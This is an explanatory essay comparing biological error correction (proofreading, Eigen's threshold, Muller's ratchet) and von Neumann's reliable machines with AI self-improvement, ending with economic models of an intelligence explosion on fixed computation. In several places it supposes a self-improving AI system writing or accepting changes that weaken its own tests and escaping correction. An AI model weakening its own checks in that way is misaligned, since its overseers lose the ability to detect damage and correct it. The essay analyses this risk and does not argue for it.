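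The energy makes the middle step practically irreversible. Without it, activated molecules could turn back into the earlier form, and molecules from the surrounding liquid could enter the activated form directly, bypassing the first check. The system would settle into equilibrium, where the proportions of right and wrong molecules depend only on how strongly each binds, and the error fraction would again be f, no matter how many steps there were.

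In *Direct experimental evidence for kinetic proofreading in amino acylation of tRNAIle*, Hopfield, Yamane and colleagues (1976) tested the idea on an enzyme that prepares the amino acid isoleucine for use in proteins. The enzyme sometimes picks up valine, which is only slightly smaller. Without proofreading, an enzyme would use one ATP for each finished product, whichever amino acid it attached. This enzyme used 1.5 for each isoleucine product and 270 for each valine product, so it must have discarded activated valine 269 times out of 270. The first check favoured isoleucine by a factor of about 100 and the second by a further factor of 180, which gives an error rate of about 1 in 18,000.

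The enzyme also discarded a third of the isoleucine it had activated, much as an acceptance test may reject good changes. But this waste was small compared with the gain in accuracy. If the two amino acids are equally common, the second check increases energy use by only about half and cuts errors 180-fold.

Using more energy does not always reduce errors. *An energy-speed-accuracy relation in complex networks for biological discrimination* (Wong, Amir and Gunawardena, 2017) shows that Hopfield's scheme can approach f² but never reach it, and that driving the middle step too hard raises the error fraction back towards f. The enzyme then activates molecules before the wrong ones have had time to fall off, so the first check no longer filters them out. The paper's calculations also suggest that, under certain assumptions, the energy a network uses at a given speed must grow at least with the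 logarithm of the gain in accuracy, so a hundredfold gain requires at least twice the minimum energy for a tenfold gain. *Pareto optimal fronts of kinetic proofreading* (Chiuchiu, Mondal and Pigolotti, 2022) found that schemes with more checking steps offer better trade-offs between speed, error and energy.

Squaring the error rate also requires the second check to fail independently of the first. In Hopfield's scheme it does, because random thermal motion determines when a molecule falls off, and a wrong molecule that happens to stay on through the first check is unlikely to stay on through the second. Other mistakes have a cause that persists. Jago and colleagues describe places in the *E. coli* genome next to a run of three or more Cs, where the two strands can slip out of line and then realign. One type of mutation remains unusually common there even when proofreading and mismatch repair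 are working.

Redundancy in machines also depends on errors being independent. Suppose a software test misses 1% of faulty changes. If the misses are random, running the test twice cuts the miss rate to 0.01%. If half the misses are faults the test cannot detect, the second run only cuts the rate to about 0.5%.

### Eigen's error threshold

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurate copying must be for natural selection to preserve a sequence of a given length. If a sequence has L units and copying gets each unit wrong with probability u, the chance that a copy contains no errors is (1 − u)^L, which is close to exp(−uL) when u is small.

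Now suppose that the best sequence makes W copies in the time that any other sequence makes one. Only a fraction exp(−uL) of its copies are perfect, so it replaces itself W exp(−uL) times for each time that a rival does. Errors in a rival could recreate the best sequence, but this is so rare in a long genome that it can be ignored. The best sequence therefore persists only if

W exp(−uL) > 1

Taking logarithms gives the greatest length that selection can maintain:

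L < ln(W)/u

If W is 10 and u is 0.0001, the limit is 2.303/0.0001, or about 23,000 units. A sequence of 20,000 units meets the condition because 10 × exp(−2) is 1.35, which is above 1, but at 30,000 units the product falls to 10 × exp(−3), or 0.5. Beyond the limit, the best sequence disappears even though it copies itself ten times as fast as its rivals, and the population drifts through other sequences.

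Better copying does far more than stronger selection to protect a long genome. If copying becomes ten times as accurate, so that u is 0.00001, the limit rises tenfold to about 230,000 units. If the best sequence instead becomes ten times as advantageous, so that W is 100, the limit only doubles to about 46,000.

The best sequence becomes rare well before it disappears. If its rivals are all as fit as one another, its share of the population settles at (W exp(−uL) − 1)/(W − 1). With W at 10 and u at 0.0001, its share is 30% if it is 10,000 units long and 4% if it is 20,000 units long.

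The decline is more abrupt if the sequence also does the copying. The first self-copying molecules may have worked like this, with some RNA molecules acting as enzymes that copied others. *Error thresholds for self- and cross-specific enzymatic replication* (Obermayer and Frey, 2010) describes a feedback in which errors reduce the number of good copiers, so new ones are made more slowly and their number falls further. In the simplest case, a copier helps only sequences identical to itself. If a population made up entirely of the best sequence would copy itself ten times as fast as one without it, and u is 0.0001, the paper's formula gives a length limit of only about 7,300 units. Just past that length, the share of the best sequence drops from about 24% to zero. Lowering the error rate afterwards would not bring the sequence back from a few survivors, because too few copiers would be left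 to help them.

Eigen's formula does not carry over directly to AI, because computers can copy a model's weights without error. The nearest equivalent of u is the chance that an update damages a given function of the system and the acceptance test does not detect it. If a system has 10,000 functions that must keep working, and each update has a 1 in 10,000 chance of damaging each one undetected, about 63% of updates will cause some undetected damage. W has a counterpart only if several versions compete and the better ones replace the others. Obermayer and Frey's feedback is relevant if the system also writes its own tests, because if its testing ability were damaged, more damage would go undetected.

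### What critics of the threshold have changed

Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, distinguish Eigen's threshold from extinction. In one of their examples, the best genotype has three offspring and a second genotype has two, but the best loses twice as large a share of its offspring to mutation. When the shares are 50% and 25%, each genotype leaves 1.5 unmutated offspring. If the error rate rises further, the second genotype displaces the first, but the population keeps growing. It dies out only when the second genotype loses more than half its offspring and no longer replaces itself. Biologists call this displacement by a genotype that reproduces more slowly but tolerates mutation better "survival of the flattest", because the winner sits on a plateau of similar sequences, where most mutations do little harm.

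Wilke (2005), in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, objects that most of the literature on the threshold assumes a very unusual situation, in which one sequence is superior and a vast number of others are viable and equally good. In reality, many mutations are lethal, and dead mutants do not compete. Wilke concludes from a proof by Wagner and Krall that the threshold vanishes whenever lethal mutants exist.

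Takeuchi and Hogeweg (2007), in *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants*, replied that the proof arranges genotypes in a single chain and lets each mutate only into its neighbour. A real genome can change at any position, and at several at once. When they allowed for this, making most mutants lethal created a sharp threshold in a model that otherwise had none. With or without lethal mutants, the population lost the best sequence at an error rate far below that of random copying.

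Other corrections move the threshold or make it less exact. Many mutations have no effect, so L should count only the units where a change matters. If four in five units could change harmlessly, the limit of 23,000 would allow a total length of 115,000. If errors sometimes recreate the best sequence, it never disappears completely. The exact threshold then depends on how it is defined, as *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* points out.

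These corrections mean that ln(W)/u is not a general law, but longer genomes still need lower error rates per unit. Living things follow this pattern. Many RNA viruses make about one error each time they copy their genome of about 10,000 units. *Bacillus subtilis* has a genome hundreds of times longer and makes about a thousandth as many errors each time it copies it.

### What happens when copying gets worse

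Coronaviruses are a natural test because, unlike most RNA viruses, they have a proofreading enzyme and a long genome, at 26,000 to 32,000 units. The related arteriviruses have genomes about half as long and lack the enzyme. Eckerle and colleagues disabled the enzyme in a mouse coronavirus in 2007 and in the virus that causes SARS in 2010. Mutations became about 15 times as frequent in the mouse virus and 21 times as frequent in the SARS virus.

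Both viruses survived but grew more slowly. A rough calculation shows how the SARS virus could survive. If it normally makes about one error per million units, each copy of its 30,000-unit genome contains 0.03 errors on average, and a 21-fold increase raises that to about 0.6. More than half the copies would still have no errors. Graepel and colleagues then grew the mouse virus for 250 rounds of infection and reported in 2017 that it had evolved to grow better without regaining its proofreading. In 2020 Ogando and colleagues found that disabling the same enzyme stopped the viruses that cause MERS and COVID-19 from growing at all, perhaps because the enzyme has a second function in them. Proofreading clearly lowers the error rate, but these experiments do not show that a coronavirus without it must cross Eigen's threshold.

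Drugs can raise viral mutation rates further. In 2001, Crotty, Cameron and Andino used ribavirin to raise poliovirus's mutation rate 9.7-fold, and the resulting genomes lost 99.3% of their ability to infect cells. The team called this an error catastrophe, the usual name for crossing Eigen's threshold. By Bull and colleagues' distinction, however, the virus was on the way to extinction, because no sturdier type replaced the original. Bull and colleagues also noted in 2005 that nobody had yet demonstrated a true error catastrophe in an experiment.

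A dose that raises the error rate without destroying the virus is riskier, because survivors may carry mutations that help them. The COVID-19 drug molnupiravir works by causing copying errors. In 2023, Sanderson and colleagues found the drug's characteristic pattern of mutations in viruses circulating among patients, including a few small clusters in which the mutated virus had passed from person to person.

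In *Mutator Suppression and Escape from Replication Error–Induced Extinction in Yeast*, Herr, Ogawa and colleagues (2011) combined various defects in proofreading and mismatch repair. The yeast tolerated mutation rates up to 1,000 times normal, but colonies stopped forming above about one disabling mutation per thousand copies of a gene per division. Yeast has roughly 1,000 essential genes, so at that rate each new cell loses one of them on average, and about 37% lose none. Each division produces two cells, so the multiplication number, the average number of viable cells per division, is about 0.74. On this rough calculation, the yeast died out because it could no longer replace itself.

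A few yeast cells escaped, and Herr and colleagues collected 113 independent survivors. In 39 of them, a second change in the faulty polymerase had made it more accurate, in some cases fully restoring the normal mutation rate. The others had changes elsewhere in the genome. The mutation rate also soon fell in all four of Tanneur's bacterial lines that lacked both repair systems, in one case about 50-fold. The mutations in the defective polymerase gene suggest that natural selection was responsible.

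This kind of recovery needs many competing lineages, so that those that copy more accurately can replace the rest. A company that keeps developing a single version of its AI system has no such competition within its self-improvement loop.

### Damage too small to notice

A population can also lose its best genomes by chance, even when its mutation rate is well below Eigen's threshold. The geneticist Hermann Muller described in 1964 how this happens in populations that reproduce without sex. Some individuals carry fewer harmful mutations than the rest. If all of them die or mutate, later generations cannot easily recreate their genomes, and the next-best group becomes the best. Biologists now call this process Muller's ratchet, and each such loss is one click.

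If a genome acquires U harmful mutations per generation and each one reduces reproduction by a fraction s, then about N exp(−U/s) individuals in a population of N have no harmful mutations. When U is 0.1 and s is 0.02, a population of a million has about 6,700 such individuals, but a population of 1,000 has only about seven, and chance could soon eliminate them. The ratchet therefore threatens small populations, whereas Eigen's threshold applies even to an infinite one.

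In 1990 Lin Chao reported an experiment with 20 lines of a virus that infects bacteria. He restarted each line from a single virus 40 times, which made it easy to lose the best genomes, and the lines became 22% less fit on average. In 1996 Andersson and Hughes put 444 lines of the bacterium *Salmonella* through a similar treatment for about 1,700 generations. Only five clearly grew more slowly by the end, as one would expect, since *Salmonella* copies its genome much more accurately than the virus does.

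Sexual reproduction can reverse the ratchet, because two damaged parents can have a child that inherits the undamaged parts of each. Software developers can go back to an old version, but only if they notice the damage. If each of 100 updates makes a system 0.5% worse, a test that compares each version with the previous one and can only detect changes of 1% or more will probably pass every update, and the system will end up 39% worse. Comparing the final version with the original would reveal the loss. A cell cannot make that comparison, because it keeps no copy of its ancestor's genome.

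Tumours accumulate damage while they get better at growing. Cancer researchers use "drivers" for the mutations that help a tumour grow and "passengers" for the rest. McFarland and colleagues argued in 2013 that many passengers, which researchers had long assumed to have no effect, are slightly harmful, and that natural selection removes them too slowly to prevent a build-up. In their simulations a typical driver speeds up growth by about 10% and a typical passenger slows it by about 0.1%, so about 95 passengers cancel out one driver.

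Simulated tumours tended to progress if they were above a critical size and disappear if they were below it. A large tumour has more cells in which the next driver can appear, so drivers arrive often enough to outweigh the passengers. In a small tumour, passengers can build up between drivers until the tumour shrinks, which makes the next driver even less likely.

In 2017 McFarland and colleagues tested the idea by adding passenger mutations to human cancer cells. The extra mutations slowed the cells' growth in the laboratory, and in mice they slowed tumour growth and reduced spread. The mice had weak immune systems, so an immune reaction to the mutated cells could not explain the result. In a survey of more than 7,000 human tumours published the same year, Martincorena and colleagues found hardly any sign that natural selection removes harmful mutations. This fits McFarland's claim that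 passengers escape selection, but it would fit equally well if passengers did no harm. Neither result means that cancers usually die of their mutations, and the transmissible dog tumour clearly has not.

Self-improvement could stall, like McFarland's small tumours, if minor faults elsewhere in the system cancelled out real improvements, even though each improvement had passed its test.

### Why cells do not copy more accurately

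Laboratory evolution has produced bacteria with mutation rates ten times lower than natural ones. Natural evolution therefore does not seem to have reduced copying errors as far as physics allows, despite the damage they do.

The evolutionary biologist Michael Lynch proposed that chance sets the limit on copying accuracy. Each improvement in accuracy leaves fewer errors to prevent, so the next one brings a smaller benefit. In a population of N individuals, natural selection cannot reliably favour a benefit much smaller than about 1/N, because random variation in who reproduces has a larger effect. New mutations are also more likely to damage the copying machinery than to improve it. Accuracy therefore stops improving at a point Lynch calls the drift barrier. Species with larger populations do tend to have lower mutation rates, which supports his hypothesis. Tanneur and colleagues note that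 if it is right, mutation rates may have nothing to do with the energy cost of accuracy or with any benefit from variation.

A similar barrier could apply to an AI system's tests. If a better test improves the final system by less than the random variation between training runs, developers who judge only by the final result cannot tell that the test is worth keeping.

However, accuracy takes resources, and cells appear to devote more of them to it where mistakes last. Hopfield and colleagues cite about 3 errors in 10,000 when a cell chooses between similar amino acids for a protein, compared with 1 in 100 million or fewer when it copies DNA. Every descendant inherits a faulty gene, while a faulty protein usually wears out. In AI, a mistake in a single answer is like a faulty protein, and a mistake in the code or weights that the next version inherits is like a faulty gene.

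Populations also need some errors to adapt. Bacteria with defective repair can do well when conditions change, because they produce useful mutations sooner. Once they have adapted, they gradually lose fitness as harmful mutations accumulate in other genes, and descendants with better repair may take over.

It is hard to tell whether copying errors persist because variation is useful or because greater accuracy would slow copying. One mutant poliovirus copies itself more accurately than the normal virus and causes less disease in mice. In 2006 Vignuzzi and colleagues concluded that it lacked the variety needed to spread to the brain. But in 2018 Fitzsimmons and colleagues found that the mutant also copies itself more slowly, and that this explains its weakness better than the loss of variety does. On their account, the normal virus makes many errors mainly because it copies itself quickly.

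### Keeping information and gaining it

Proofreading and mismatch repair check whether a new DNA strand matches the old one, regardless of whether the old sequence was any good. If a harmful mutation escapes repair, both strands match after the next round of copying, and the cell then copies the mutation as accurately as everything else. The same processes would also remove a helpful mutation if it were detected in time. Similarly, if an AI company's test only checks whether a new version behaves like the last one, it would reject a better algorithm along with a bug.

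Improvement requires an external signal, which living things get from their environment and which a model training on its own output may lack. Tanneur's team used such a signal to count mutations by spreading bacteria on plates containing the antibiotic rifampicin. In each generation, about one normal cell in a billion acquires a mutation that makes it resistant. The drug kills nearly all the other cells and the resistant one grows into a colony, whereas without the drug its mutation would be just another copying error. Bacteria without mismatch repair produced resistant cells about 85 times as often, but they also produced more harmful mutations elsewhere in their genomes, including many that rifampicin does not remove.

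## Can a machine made of unreliable parts work reliably?

Early computers contained thousands of vacuum tubes, any of which could fail at any moment. The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped design some of these machines, asked how a brain with about ten billion nerve cells could run for decades without a fatal error when nerve cells fail too. Between 1948 and 1952 he worked out two ideas that bear on self-improvement. One is that a machine must reach a minimum level of complexity before it can build others as complex as itself. The other is that a machine can be far more reliable than its parts, as long as each part is reliable enough.

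### Building something more complex than the builder

In lectures from 1949, included in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), von Neumann pointed out that common sense gives two opposite answers to whether a machine can build one better than itself. A machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes. To build anything, a machine needs both a complete description of the thing and the equipment to follow that description, so each generation of machines ought to be simpler than the last. Yet living things reproduce without getting simpler, and they evolved from much simpler ancestors.

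A year earlier, in *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann had outlined a machine that avoids the decline. It floats among a large supply of spare parts. One component, the builder, makes whatever a set of instructions describes. Another, the copier, duplicates instructions without acting on them. A controller runs the builder to make a new machine and the copier to duplicate the instructions, then puts the copy inside the new machine and releases it. If the instructions describe these three components, the machine reproduces itself.

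The instructions can also describe an extra device for the machine to build. A random change to the description of the three components usually stops reproduction, but if the change is in the description of the extra device, the machine still reproduces and its descendants build the altered version. Von Neumann concluded that machines below some minimum complexity produce simpler offspring, while those above it can produce offspring as complex as themselves or more so. In the 1949 lectures he guessed that the minimum was in the millions of simple parts, and admitted the idea would remain vague until somebody defined complexity.

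Von Neumann was not interested in copying alone, which he thought trivial. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* notes that even crystals copy themselves, and interprets his threshold as the minimum complexity needed for evolution by natural selection. A later paper, *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems*, proves a version of the threshold claim. It gives each system a "generation rank" and shows that descendants can avoid a decline in rank only if the parent's rank reaches a threshold.

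Today's AI models, with billions of weights, have far more parts than von Neumann's guess at the threshold. But he claimed only that complexity could grow above the threshold if the process was "properly arranged". In his design, anything new enters through a change in the instructions, and no component checks whether the change is worth having.

### Three parts and a vote

After the 1948 talk, an audience member questioned whether a machine could correct errors that its designers had not foreseen. Von Neumann replied by describing a machine that makes one error in every 10 billion operations, running a problem that takes a trillion. It will make about 100 errors, so its answer is worthless. If three such machines compare results after every operation and continue with whatever value at least two of them agree on, they go wrong only when two err on the same operation. The chance of that during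 the whole problem is about one in 33 million. If the machines compared only their final answers, all three would almost certainly be wrong.

Voting also helps when the parts are much worse. Suppose each of three parts fails 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that exactly two fail is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99, or 0.0297%, and the chance that all three fail is 0.0001%. The majority is therefore wrong 0.0298% of the time, about 1/34 as often as a single part. In general, if each part fails with probability η, the majority fails with probability 3η² − 2η³.

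This calculation assumes that the device counting the votes never fails. If it also fails 1% of the time, the result is wrong about 1.03% of the time, slightly more often than a single part. Von Neumann (1952) found a way round this problem in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures published in 1956. His machine carries each signal on a bundle of wires instead of one. If at least 93% of the wires are on, the bundle means yes, and if at most 7% are on, it means no. Many parts work side by side on each bundle, so no single failure can spoil the outcome. Further layers of parts then compare wires, which pushes a bundle that is mostly on closer to fully on.

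The method works only if each part fails less than about 1.07% of the time. Above that rate, some risk of failure remains however large the bundles are. If parts fail 0.5% of the time, an operation on bundles of 1,000 wires fails about 3% of the time, but with 10,000 wires it fails about three times in 10 billion. The threshold depends on the design. For another design, based on repeated three-way votes, von Neumann's proof required a failure rate below 0.73%, and he showed that such votes cannot help once the parts fail more than one time in six.

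Eigen's error threshold for genomes also limits the error rate of each unit, but it becomes stricter as the genome gets longer, while von Neumann's threshold is the same for a machine of any size. A bigger machine needs only slightly larger bundles, because making them 25% larger can make each operation more than a thousand times as reliable.

Reliability requires a great deal of extra hardware. Von Neumann estimated that a computer with 2,500 tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to average eight hours between errors, which was impractical in 1952. Stored information also needs continual maintenance. If a one-bit memory refreshes itself every cycle and fails 1% of the time, it has only a 57% chance of being right after 100 cycles, little better than guessing. Gács (1986) likewise concluded that a reliable computer with unreliable parts must actively maintain stored information and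 do many things in parallel.

### When the parts fail together

As with proofreading in cells, all these gains depend on errors being independent. Suppose each part still fails 1% of the time, but one in ten of those failures has a cause that makes all three parts fail at once. The majority is then wrong about 0.124% of the time, more than four times as often as when failures are independent. Adding parts hardly helps, because even a thousand would all fail together 0.1% of the time. If every failure had a shared cause, the majority would be wrong as often as a single part.

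Von Neumann called it unrealistic to assume that parts fail independently, since a part's failures may depend on its inputs, its history and its surroundings. His design shuffles the wires in each bundle so that errors do not keep returning to the same parts. He warned that without the shuffling, a machine with feedback might perpetuate its errors.

If a committee of AI models consists of copies of one model, its members share the same training, so a change that misleads one is likely to mislead the rest. Adding a separate supervisor doesn't fully solve the problem either. In the 1948 discussion, von Neumann noted that if a second machine watches the first, nobody checks the second, and that adding a third to watch the second leaves the third unchecked.

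### A million steps without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had language models vote after every step of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another with the help of a third. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, leading models that had to produce the whole list of moves rarely succeeded beyond five or six disks.

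Meyerson and colleagues made a separate call to the model for each move, giving it the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a simple strategy. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model was to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it was to make the only legal move that left the smallest disk in place. The model returned its move and the new position, which went to the next call. No call had to read through thousands of earlier moves, a task that tends to make a model's answers less reliable.

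For each move, the system collected answers until one of them was three votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p and all the wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

where k is the lead required. The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap one, and it got something like one answer in a thousand wrong. At exactly that rate, the formula gives these results:

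| Lead required | Chance that a given move is wrong | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

In the actual run, the system made every move correctly.

Each extra vote in the required lead cuts the error rate about a thousandfold, so the lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, and the total cost grows in proportion to s ln s. On the same assumptions, a task a thousand times longer would need a lead of four instead of three and cost about 1,300 times as much. The cost rises much faster if each call has to handle more moves, because two long lists of moves rarely match exactly. Under the paper's formula, using 10,000 moves per call costs more than 10,000 times as much as using one.

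The errors were not fully independent. More moves than expected had their first two answers wrong. Meyerson and colleagues reduced the number by discarding answers that were very long or in the wrong format, which suggested that the model had become confused. One move, number 10,241, still needed 18 votes. In two different wrong answers printed in the paper, the model mistook the disk at the bottom of a peg for the one at the top. The right answer won, but if the model had usually made this mistake on even one move, the whole solution would have failed.

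The method depends on knowing the steps in advance. The experimenters supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step, and the puzzle's rules determined the right answer to each one. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary computer program can solve the puzzle easily. They wanted to test execution separately from what they call insight, the ability to work out a plan. In a smaller experiment, they had models divide up multiplication problems, voting on how to do so. The models solved every problem with five-digit numbers and, with enough votes, about 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

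Voting could help a self-improving system carry out a long experiment that somebody has already planned. It is much less clear how voting would help the system choose the experiment, because nobody can list in advance the steps that lead to a better AI system.

### Copying, carrying out and judging

A self-improving system can make at least three kinds of error. It can copy a file wrongly, carry out a known step wrongly, or judge wrongly that a change is an improvement.

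Checksums have almost eliminated copying errors in computers. A checksum is a short number that a computer calculates from a file's contents. After copying the file, the computer calculates the number again from the copy, and if the two numbers differ, it makes a new copy. With a checksum of 256 binary digits, the chance that random damage goes unnoticed is about one in 10⁷⁷. But a checksum shows only that the copy matches the original, so it can't detect faults that were already in the original program.

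Redundancy takes extra computation, but it reduces errors in carrying out a known step as long as the right answer is more common than any wrong one. If a wrong answer is more common, voting makes errors more likely. Suppose a model is right only 40% of the time when it judges whether a subtle change is an improvement. By the formula above, requiring a lead of three votes lowers its chance of being right to 23%, and requiring a lead of ten lowers it to about 2%, even though a larger lead makes the wrong verdict look more convincing.

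A system can sometimes check a change against an external signal, such as the measured speed of a new kernel, instead of relying on judgment. It is harder to measure whether a change has made the system a better researcher. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, points out that most changes help in some areas and hurt in others, and asks how to compare a program that is better at chess with one that is better at poker. A system may also have to assess successors more intelligent than itself, which Yampolskiy considers an unsolved problem.

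The comparison with DNA copying is weakest here, because a proposed improvement is supposed to differ from the original and so has no template like the old DNA strand to be checked against. Computers can already prevent almost all errors of the kind that a cell's repair systems catch. An AI system has difficulty judging whether a change is an improvement, which cells leave to natural selection.

Not every error needs correcting. In the 1949 lectures, von Neumann argued that something as complicated as an organism would not run "for a millisecond" if it had to catch and explain every fault. He thought organisms ignore errors that do not matter and work around those that do, until too many incurable errors build up. Yampolskiy sees a danger even in bugs that do not affect performance, because they are hard to detect and may build up, as mutations do, until the system breaks down or evaluates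 later versions incorrectly.

### Does error correction let knowledge grow without limit?

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, is more hopeful about what error correction can achieve. In a 2021 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler, he described error correction as the whole point of human thought. He argued that people might be mistaken about anything and never understand anything fully, but no barrier stops them from understanding it better. He considers belief in such a barrier equivalent to belief in the supernatural, because whatever lay beyond it might as well be the work of Zeus.

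Barnum's (2012) review of Deutsch's 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* sets out more of the reasoning. Every regularity in nature has an explanation, so problems are solvable, and people fail to solve them only when they lack the necessary knowledge. They acquire that knowledge by proposing explanations and trying to refute them. On this view, a mistaken theory does not prevent later progress, because people can replace it with a better one. If the same is true of an AI system that can criticise its own ideas, there would be no fixed limit on what it could come to understand.

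Deutsch does not think copying what works is enough. In the interview he cites the animal behaviour researcher Richard Byrne, who observed gorillas learning a complicated way of getting at food by imitating each other. Gorillas with a disabled thumb kept making a movement that no longer had any effect, apparently because they did not know what it was for. An AI system that reused successful training methods without knowing why they worked might also keep useless steps.

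Even if Deutsch is right that people can correct any error, they may not find a particular one, or find it soon. Two of his own examples show how long the delay can be. In Conversations with Tyler, he says that early humans were able to explain things for tens or hundreds of thousands of years but used the ability only to pass on existing customs. He also believes that most physicists reject the many-universes interpretation of quantum mechanics because their teachers passed on bad philosophy. Either he is right and a profession devoted to testing ideas has missed a major error for generations, or he is wrong about the interpretation and has missed an error himself.

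In the review, Barnum objects that it is "far from settled" how science replaces false theories with ones closer to the truth. Barnum also criticises Deutsch for rejecting inductive reasoning, which would be a serious mistake if it meant that evidence can never make a general claim more probable. Acceptance tests rely on such inferences. Developers keep a change that does well on a sample of tasks because they expect it to do well on others.

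Deutsch's argument also requires criticism to continue, but it might stop if a self-improving system accepted a change that weakened its own tests. People or an external signal might still reveal the damage, but only if the system still took input from them.

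## Can a fixed supply of computation stop the loop?

Correcting errors and looking for new improvements both take computation. The loop could still speed up on the same machines if software efficiency rose faster than research became harder. Economists have an equation that compares these two effects.

### An equation for research

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed this equation for technological progress:

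dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is. The power λ accounts for researchers repeating each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.6). The power β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of A causes a 24% drop in the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve. A fixed number of researchers would keep improving technology, but by a smaller percentage every year. Jones explained steady growth by proposing that better technology had supported a growing population, which supplied more researchers.

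AI could supply them without a growing population. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord sets out how this changes the equation. Suppose that AI systems can do all the research, and let A now stand for software efficiency, meaning how much research work the software does with a given amount of computation. If C is the computation available, the amount of AI labour is C × A. Putting this in place of L gives:

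dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

When C is constant, this has the form dA/dt = kA^r, where the growth exponent r is 1 + λ − β. If λ is greater than β, the exponent is above 1 and percentage growth rises over time. The loop can then accelerate without new machines, because every gain in efficiency lets the existing machines run more AI researchers. The table shows what happens if the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

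| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = β | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth exponent, 1 + λ − β | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Returns ratio, λ/β | 1.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Time for 10 doublings | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Time for 20 doublings | 7.2 years | 20 years | 101 years |

When λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take only 7.7 years in total, so efficiency in the equation becomes infinite at that point, a mathematical singularity. When λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, so efficiency still grows without limit, but more and more slowly.

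In this model, the amount of computation affects only the speed of improvement. With half as many machines and a λ of 0.6, everything takes 1.5 times as long, and the singularity comes after 11.7 years instead of 7.7.

The existing supply is also large. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's machines can generate about ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. An AI agent produces about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a working day, so the machines could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that a system as good as an expert would need no more computation to run than today's systems.

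The returns ratio, λ/β, differs from the growth exponent, though some papers call both of them r. It is the number of times efficiency can double, after a doubling of the research workforce, before percentage growth falls back to its earlier rate. Under full automation on fixed hardware, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the workforce, so the ratio gives the number of further doublings that each doubling supports. The exponent exceeds 1 exactly when the ratio does, but the ratio alone does not determine how sharply growth accelerates. A λ of 0.3 and a β of 0.2 also give a ratio of 1.5, but the exponent is only 1.1, and each doubling takes 93% as long as the last instead of 87%.

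### How large are the returns?

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. For three areas of AI research, the central estimates of the returns ratio lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean accelerating growth. But the 90% intervals are wide (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2), and two of them include values below 1.

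Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Because β is so close to 1, the growth exponent and the returns ratio are both about 1.39. Each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues calculate that, with an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, after which progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Jones assumed that duplicated effort would keep λ at 1 or below. Chan and colleagues warn that the data come from years when computation grew rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have depended on extra machines. This could explain the high λ. If so, the true ratio would be lower on fixed hardware.

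Ho and Whitfill show that a fixed supply of computation could cut the returns ratio to about a third of its value. If computation accounts for about two-thirds of the research input and labour for one-third, doubling the labour alone raises the total input by only 26%. A returns ratio of 1.9, for instance, would fall to about 0.6, and because that is below 1, growth would slow down instead of accelerating. They propose settling the question by experiment, for example by giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computation and comparing their progress.

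Other omissions could make the estimates too low. Most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. They also measure labour by the number of researchers, though even a very large number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace an exceptional one.

### Research needs experiments as well as thought

A more basic problem is that the equation treats research as thought alone. Most new training methods also need trial runs, and a larger workforce does not add machines to run them on. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the ability to do research tasks more efficiently from the ability to take over tasks that only people could do before. But this more detailed model also leaves out computation for experiments, so it cannot show when a shortage of experiments would prevent an intelligence explosion.

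The strength of the objection depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computation, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If the elasticity is above 1, economists call the two inputs substitutes, and enough careful thought can make up for almost any shortage of experiments. If it is below 1, they are complements, and extra thought helps less and less. At zero they are perfect complements, like left and right shoes. The usual formula for combining them is:

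F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is the total research effort, K is the computation for experiments, L is labour, γ is the weight on computation and σ is the elasticity. When σ is below 1, F cannot exceed γ^(1/ρ) × K, however much labour there is. The next table gives this ceiling as a multiple of today's pace, assuming the two inputs have equal weight and the pace is proportional to F.

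| Elasticity of substitution | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | about 100 times |
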